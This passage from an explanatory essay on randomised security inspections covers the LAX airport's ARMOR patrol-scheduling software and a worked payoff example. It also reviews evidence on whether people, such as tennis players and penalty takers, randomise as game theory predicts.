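Unpredictable inspections were also harder to organise, because inspectors had to be on call for longer. The publicity campaign, which asked consumers not to buy hake in September, reduced sales by about 13 percentage points and was almost as cost-effective as inspections. The government later chose to expand the campaign.

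### A computed mix at Los Angeles airport

The researchers in India and Chile didn't calculate an equilibrium, but Los Angeles airport police have used software that calculates a mixed strategy from a game. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes the system, ARMOR, which the police adopted in August 2007. It schedules vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals.

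ARMOR assumes that attackers can watch long enough to learn the probabilities but can't see the next draw. Security experts estimate what an attack on each target would be worth to each side, with and without a guard present. The software then finds the mix with the best expected payoff for the police, given that the attacker will choose the most attractive target. It can also allow for several types of attacker with different aims.

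Suppose the police can guard one of two terminals. The payoffs for the first terminal come from an illustration by Jain and colleagues, and those for the second are invented.

| Target | Police, attacker if guarded | Police, attacker if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| First terminal | 5, −10 | −20, 30 |
| Second terminal | 5, −10 | −10, 10 |

If the police guard each terminal half the time, the attacker expects 10 from the first and 0 from the second. The attacker therefore chooses the first, and the police expect −7.5. If the police guard the first terminal with probability c, the attacker is indifferent when

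30 − 40c = 20c − 10, which gives c = ⅔

With c just below ⅔, the attacker still slightly prefers the first terminal, and the police expect a payoff of about −3.3. Always guarding the first terminal would give the police −10, because the attacker would go to the second.

It is much harder to tell whether ARMOR has made the airport safer. The police found 4 drug-related offences at checkpoints in the 15 months before they adopted it, and 30 in 2008, but Jain and colleagues caution that the number of checkpoints also changed. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day and left it in the same place (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010, *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*). Afterwards, a larger budget allowed them to run several. More checkpoints would probably have found more offences even on a predictable schedule.

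Arrests are an ambiguous measure because a system that deters offenders may catch fewer of them. Taylor and colleagues note that measuring deterrence directly would require knowing how many attacks didn't happen. They also consider it impractical, and possibly unethical, to switch the system off on some days for comparison. Jain and colleagues add that attackers who noticed the switching would behave differently from attackers facing a settled policy.

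The other evaluations mostly compared ARMOR with a mix that gave every target the same probability. In simulations, three dog units on ARMOR's schedule did better than six on an equal mix, but the simulations assumed that the game's payoffs and its model of the attacker were correct. In laboratory tests, paid volunteers planned attacks on treasure guarded by pirates. ARMOR's schedules did better than an equal mix whether the volunteers saw the pirates' strategy perfectly, partly or not at all. Some newer schedules designed to exploit human mistakes did even better against certain players. These results support weighting the probabilities by what is at stake, but they don't measure how much the airport gained by becoming unpredictable.

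### Do people randomise as the theory says?

People are poor at producing random sequences, which is one reason to let software make the draw. Before ARMOR, the airport police tried to vary their schedules by hand, but Jain and colleagues found that they never used the same checkpoint two days running. An attacker who saw one day's checkpoint knew that road would be clear the next day. If each of five roads were equally likely to be drawn, the same road would come up on consecutive days a fifth of the time, and only about one 30-day schedule in 650 would have no such repeats.

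Tennis and football provide well-known tests of whether experts do better. A tennis player can serve to the receiver's left or right, and a penalty taker can shoot to either side of the goal. In equilibrium, a player should succeed equally often with either side, and each choice should be independent of earlier ones.

Mark Walker and John Wooders's 2001 study of serves in major tennis matches found that success rates on the two sides were close to equal, but players switched sides more often than chance would predict. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta's 2003 study of 1,417 penalty kicks found equal success rates and no detectable dependence on earlier choices. But equal success rates are fairly weak evidence in a small sample. With 100 serves to each side and a success rate of about 65%, a gap of up to 13 percentage points would be consistent with chance.

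Laboratory players resemble the tennis players more than the penalty takers. In Barry O'Neill's 1987 card-game experiment, players on average chose each card about as often as equilibrium predicts, but James Brown and Robert Rosenthal later showed that the players' choices depended on earlier rounds. A defender can therefore use the right proportions and still be predictable.

The field experiments don't test whether inspectors can make their own schedules unpredictable, because researchers drew up the unpredictable schedules in both. If the police in Rajasthan or the inspectors in Chile had chosen the days themselves, offenders might have found a pattern.

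### Moving an inspector and choosing a detector

The experiments support the assumption, used in the games in earlier sections, that people notice a fixed pattern and exploit its gaps. Some people did so within weeks, without seeing any official schedule. But the experiments provide little evidence of how much a defender would gain by choosing detectors at random.

An inspector who can be in only one place leaves the others unwatched, like the utility company with too few sensors, so randomising has a large advantage. A defender with several detectors can often run all of them on every item instead. Neither field experiment included the equivalent policy of checking every road or market at once.

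Both experiments also kept the inspection method fixed and varied only where and when inspectors looked. The breath test was the same on every road, and the fish inspectors followed the same search procedure at every stall. Vendors who hid fish or claimed that it was frozen were exploiting a weakness in that procedure, much as an attacker exploits a weakness in a detector, and changing the day of the visit doesn't fix it. Inspectors could have varied the search, for example by opening coolers at random, but the experiment didn't test this.

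Defenders who use software detectors don't have to rely on these comparisons. Taylor and colleagues point out that in fraud detection, a defender can test several classifiers on the same live data, and investigators can often find out later which cases were fraudulent. An airport can usually run only one security policy at a time, and it rarely learns what it missed.
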